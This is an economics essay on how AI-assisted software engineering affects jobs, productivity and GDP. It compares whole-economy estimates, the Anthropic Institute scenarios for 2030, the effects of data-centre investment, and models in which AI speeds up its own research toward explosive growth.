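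Narayanan and Kapoor add that cheaper software will bring much more demand for it, and therefore for engineers. This is in tension with their argument that writing code was never the bottleneck, which limits how much faster coding can lower costs. They cite a review that found developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time writing code. If coding takes 30 percent of an engineer's time, making it instant cuts the cost of her work by at most 30 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of jobs would then rise by about 20 percent. For a much larger rise, either demand would have to be extremely elastic or AI would have to speed up deciding and delivering as well, which Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't do much.

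Their prediction that AI won't cause mass layoffs has held up well. The payment company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and attributed the cuts to AI, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic. New York asks companies to tick a box if automation contributed to a mass layoff. Narayanan and Kapoor report that only one company had done so by late May, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, but Raymond and Dillon also find no rise in departures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the fall in young people's jobs came mainly from reduced hiring.

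The newest data show little growth in demand for engineers. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that engineering vacancies at technology companies grew 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent over the past year. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 hired in 2022. Employment can still grow when hiring halves if fewer people leave than are hired, but there are fewer openings for newcomers.

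SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, cites more encouraging data from mid-2026, which showed that online job ads for developers had grown faster over the previous year than ads for other occupations. Engineers may be moving to banks, hospitals and other firms that write their own software, which Rachitsky's vacancy data would miss because they cover only technology companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think the share of engineers in such firms might grow. The evidence for this is still thin, and job ads show only plans to hire.

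The shift towards experienced engineers supports their account more clearly. If AI mostly replaces execution, people who did little else should suffer first, and junior engineers in coding-heavy jobs have done so. The shift also means total demand for engineers can look healthy while beginners struggle to enter the field.

### Where the engineers go

In the opening example, 500,000 engineers had to leave their jobs, but so far the adjustment has mostly fallen on people who never got an engineering job. In the short run this probably reduces output less than layoffs would, because a graduate who takes a job in another field gives up less experience than a laid-off engineer with ten years in the profession.

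*As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a difficult job market for new graduates, especially in software. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates in all subjects reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 instead of adding the expected 90,000, although overall unemployment fell to 4 percent (Associated Press, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). With so little hiring, people who would have become engineers may take longer to find work that uses their skills, which would delay part of the gain to GDP.

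The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that jobs for developers, software testers and quality analysts will grow 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3.5 percent for all occupations. That is about 1 percent a year, close to the growth Crane and Soto found for coders after ChatGPT's release and far below the rate before it.

Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, which suggests that students are less confident about the job market. They choose a subject by what they expect the market to be like when they graduate, so the fall doesn't prove that jobs have disappeared. Most who start a four-year degree in 2026 will finish in 2030, and firms that hire few juniors now will have fewer experienced engineers by then. If demand for software is elastic, firms could face a shortage of the people they rely on to decide and deliver.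 That shortage would raise engineers' pay, and software would get cheaper more slowly than AI alone would allow.

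## How the software channel compares with other estimates of AI's effect

Most estimates of AI's effect on the economy cover every kind of work, including that of lawyers who use AI to draft contracts and chemists who use it to choose which compounds to test. An estimate limited to software engineering excludes these people, as well as the builders and electricians who work on data centres, so it should be much smaller. But the whole-economy estimates vary so widely that a plausible figure for software is almost as large as the lowest of them.

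### Adding estimates without counting a gain twice

Suppose a law firm orders a program that checks contracts. AI cuts the cost of writing it from $100,000 to $70,000, and the AI inside the program then saves the firm's lawyers $200,000 worth of time. The $30,000 saving belongs to the software engineering channel and the $200,000 to AI's direct use in law, so an economist can add them. But an economist who studied only the law firm would probably record all $230,000 as AI's benefit to lawyers. Adding a national estimate for software to that figure would count the $30,000 twice.

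The same division applies to most research. When a drug company's engineers use AI to write laboratory software, the saving counts under software engineering, and any gain from its chemists using AI to find better compounds is additional.

Research on AI is harder to separate. When faster software engineering helps an AI company release a better model, lawyers can use that model to draft contracts faster. An economist could credit the gain to software engineering, where it began, or to law, where it appears, but crediting it to both would count it twice.

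Data centres overlap with software too, because coding tools run on them. If a firm pays $20,000 a year for an engineer's AI tools and she produces $60,000 more, GDP rises by at most $60,000. That sum already includes the AI company's $20,000 in revenue, so adding it again would overstate the gain by a third.

### The same formula with different inputs

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got 6.8 percent. The formula multiplies four numbers, which the MIT Stone Center lists side by side. A task is "exposed" if AI could do it or help with it.

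| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of output in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's result, for example, is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066.

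The share of exposed tasks contributes most to the difference between the two results. If Acemoglu had used 60 percent and kept the other inputs, the gain would have been 2.0 percent. Changing only the share that is profitable to automate would have given 1.4 percent, and changing only the cost saving would have given 1.0 percent.

Exposure is also hard to measure. Researchers often estimate it by rating lists of job tasks, and the result depends on how much AI must help with a task for it to count as exposed. For software engineering, where AI can already help with most tasks, the main uncertainty is how much engineers gain from it.

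Whole-economy estimates already include software engineers, so a better figure for software should replace the existing one rather than be added to the total. With Acemoglu's inputs, AI does 23 percent of exposed work and saves 27 percent on it, for an average saving of about 6 percent across exposed work. If all software engineering is exposed and has a weight of 2 percent, it contributes about 0.12 point of his 0.66 percent total. The 30 percent gain in GitHub releases implies a contribution of 0.5 point instead, which would raise the total to a little over 1 percent. With the 12 percent upper limit from Chen and Stratton's study of firms, the total would be about 0.8 percent.

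If every engineer gained as much as the GitHub developers did, software engineering alone would provide about three-quarters of the gain Acemoglu expected from AI across all work over ten years, and his total would almost certainly be too low. The evidence from firms is easier to reconcile with his total, because a 12 percent gain would provide only about a third of it.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high and gives a lower figure of 0.53 percent, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. This is a better argument against applying software results to other professions than against the software results themselves, because an engineer can test whether a program works and a manager choosing between two job candidates has no similar test.

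### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a similar formula in their scenarios, which Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published in September 2026. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The table shows their main assumptions and the results for the start of 2030, with cost savings converted from logarithms to percentages.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
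| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually do with AI or hand over to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving on that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces a person instead of helping one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
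| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. Its first three inputs are almost the same as his, and the main difference is that the gain arrives in six years instead of ten. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI does about 30 percent of all work, the same as in the extreme scenario. The extreme scenario produces about twice their TFP gain because AI saves more on each task.

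GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add capital. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3 percent larger than without AI. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so this adds about 0.9 percent to GDP, on top of the 0.7 percent from TFP. The immediate software gain of 0.5 percent is therefore comparable to the TFP row, and the long-run gain of 1.2 to 2.4 percent, which includes extra capital, is comparable to the GDP row.

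That long-run gain is about as large as AI's whole effect on GDP in the modest scenario, which also covers managers, teachers, salespeople and office staff. Some of the software gain will come after 2030, and the evidence from firms implies a smaller gain of 0.5 to 1.0 percent. Even so, the modest scenario implies little gain from AI outside software.

The results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the same AI raises GDP by 21 percent if capital responds weakly and by 43 percent if firms can get as much capital as they want at an unchanged return. The long-run software figures are based on the second assumption, which gives higher estimates.

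Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and put the answers into their model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario, but results for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The survey is useful as a record of expectations, but it can't be used to determine which scenario is right.

### Whether growth could reach double digits

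Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. People who would readily predict 15 percent growth might hesitate to predict a hundredfold increase in income. An economy that grows by 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6 percent becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

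They argue that double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold together. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, rather than shift their money to things that still need human work or scarce materials. Firms need buyers for the extra output and have to invest to produce it. Cyberattacks that use AI must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to automate research well enough for technology itself to grow explosively.

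The last condition seems too strict for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by more than 15 percent in a year even though research adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030. Korinek and colleagues get this result from rapid automation of ordinary work. But they assume AI keeps improving quickly, and decades of growth at that rate would be much harder to explain without faster research.

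Reaching Moll and Imas's own baseline of 4 to 5 percent annual GDP growth, which they don't offer as a forecast, would still take far more than faster software engineering. After 15 years at 4.7 percent, GDP would be almost 50 percent higher than after 15 years at 2 percent. A long-run GDP gain of 2.4 percent from software would provide only about a twentieth of that difference. Most of the difference would have to come from AI in other work, much larger software gains than researchers have measured so far, or faster research.

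They suspect that people in the AI industry expect too much of AI because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. This is plausible, since people in the industry work among many software engineers, who have adopted AI unusually fast. Moll has backed his scepticism with a public bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

### Little sign in the productivity data so far

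Carollo and colleagues think AI's small effect on productivity is likely to become large and persistent. They compare AI to earlier general purpose technologies, which spread widely, kept improving and led to many related inventions.

The small effect in the NBER estimate so far is consistent with all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In the scenarios, AI affects 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and people use it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks. With the cost savings that Korinek and colleagues assume for that date, TFP would be only about 0.25 to 0.4 percent higher than without AI. Most of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so weak productivity data in 2026 are poor evidence against the extreme one.

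*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, compares two measures for the year to the first quarter of 2026. Labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent, but TFP grew by only 0.07 percent after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco removed the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. The TFP figure makes it hard to credit AI with a productivity boom, although one year of data is too noisy to rule out a gain of a tenth or two of a percentage point from AI.

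### Building data centres and using them

AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Harvard economist Jason Furman reports that the United States now spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend, and found that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

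Imports explain most of the gap between the spending and its effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra went on imports, leaving about 0.3 percent of GDP for American builders and manufacturers. Shareholders in AI companies have also spent some of their gains from rising share prices, which brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent.

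An earlier calculation by Furman seemed to imply a much larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that US GDP, excluding investment in data centres and information technology, grew at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. But this doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without that investment. With fewer data centres, the country would also have imported less equipment, interest rates might have been lower, and some of the builders would have worked on other projects.

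The newer estimate may be too low. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it using data from calmer times. He also recommends checking its results against other models.

None of this is a productivity gain. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $7.5 billion going to imported equipment and $2.5 billion to work in the United States. GDP rises by up to $2.5 billion while construction lasts, even if the company never uses the computers. Furman estimates that if the boom stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

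Once a data centre is running, it adds to output in a different way. *AI and the Economy* (2026) separates the output gained by adding AI as another form of capital from the output gained because AI raises TFP. Adding capital is like installing the bakery's second oven, and raising TFP is like rearranging its kitchen. Furman's estimate includes neither effect. He sees some signs of higher productivity from AI, but describes them as "debatable and not large".

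For now, AI companies are paying for these gains in advance. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, notes that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest American technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations, for the first time.

An economist explaining the level of GDP in 2026 can add Furman's 0.3 percent to an estimate for software. But it would be a mistake to add that figure to an estimate of productivity, or to a forecast for 2035 that doesn't assume the building boom will last that long.

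### When faster software leads to better AI

The software estimates so far value an engineer's work at roughly what firms pay for it. That value could be far too low for an engineer at an AI company. If she helps produce a better model sooner, people in every occupation can benefit, and her salary doesn't reflect most of that benefit.

If AI eventually raises GDP by 8.3 percent, as in the substantial scenario, and faster engineering makes every step of that rise happen a year earlier, a $30 trillion economy would gain about $2.5 trillion in total. That is about four times its annual spending on all software engineering, which is $600 billion using the 2 percent weight.

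A better model can also speed up the engineers who build the next one. The size of this effect depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that 1 percent more research effort adds only about 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas in the long run. If AI adds 10 percent to research effort, and each improvement in ideas raises effort by the same percentage, the next round adds 3.5 percent and the one after that 1.2 percent. The total levels off at about 15 percent. If each 1 percent of effort added more than 1 percent to ideas, every round would be larger than the last, and growth would keep accelerating.

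Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model in which automation can push research past that point. As AI takes over research tasks, it offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress in one field speeds up research in others. The effects may start slowly and then compound rapidly. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about the model, explosive growth would begin once AI automated 13 percent of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 percent would be enough to double long-run growth.

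Korinek also co-wrote this paper, but research adds very little in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Those scenarios leave out the feedback because new ideas raise productivity generally but don't automate more work. Korinek and colleagues instead include the effects of AI improving itself in their assumed cost savings. They say their figure for research is probably a lower bound, but adding a separate gain from faster AI research to the extreme scenario could easily count that gain twice.

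AI use is well below the 13 percent threshold. In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, and in some of that work it only helped them. The threshold also depends on AI automating hardware research as much as everything else. According to World Commerce Review, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. Better software can help design chips, but someone still has to build and test them.

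Other models require more automation. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent of them. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI does about 30 percent of all work and growth is 15 percent. The models all imply that automation on that scale would transform the economy, but they are of little use in judging how soon it could happen.

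### Computing power, experiments and adoption

AI companies need chips as well as code to improve their models. Carollo and colleagues describe how researchers test new methods in many small training runs before using the successful ones in a final large run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for the chips to run it.

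The formula used earlier for the whole economy shows how much this could matter. Suppose engineers' work makes up 30 percent of a laboratory's research costs and computing the other 70 percent (both figures are invented), with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the laboratory got no more computing power, doubling the engineers' productivity would speed up research by about 18 percent, and even unlimited productivity would speed it up by only 43 percent.

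Better code can loosen this limit by getting more out of each chip. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research somewhat. But researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms, so the two limits are hard to separate.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies an older argument from the economist William Baumol to AI. As some tasks become very cheap, those that remain hard to automate make up more of the total cost and limit overall growth. This can prevent explosive growth even when AI helps to produce new ideas. The argument depends on some essential tasks staying hard to automate, and AI has recently taken over several kinds of research work that seemed to be. The argument is more convincing for experiments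 in factories and hospitals than for those that run entirely on computers.

Even much better models would have little effect on the rest of the economy until people there used them widely. In Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula, AI as capable as in the extreme scenario would raise TFP by 14.4 percent if people used it for 60 percent of suitable work, but by only 2.4 percent if they used it for 10 percent, as in mid-2026. AI companies can improve a model in months, while a hospital may need years to change how it works, so an estimate limited to software may be much too low for the 2030s without being far wrong for 2027.
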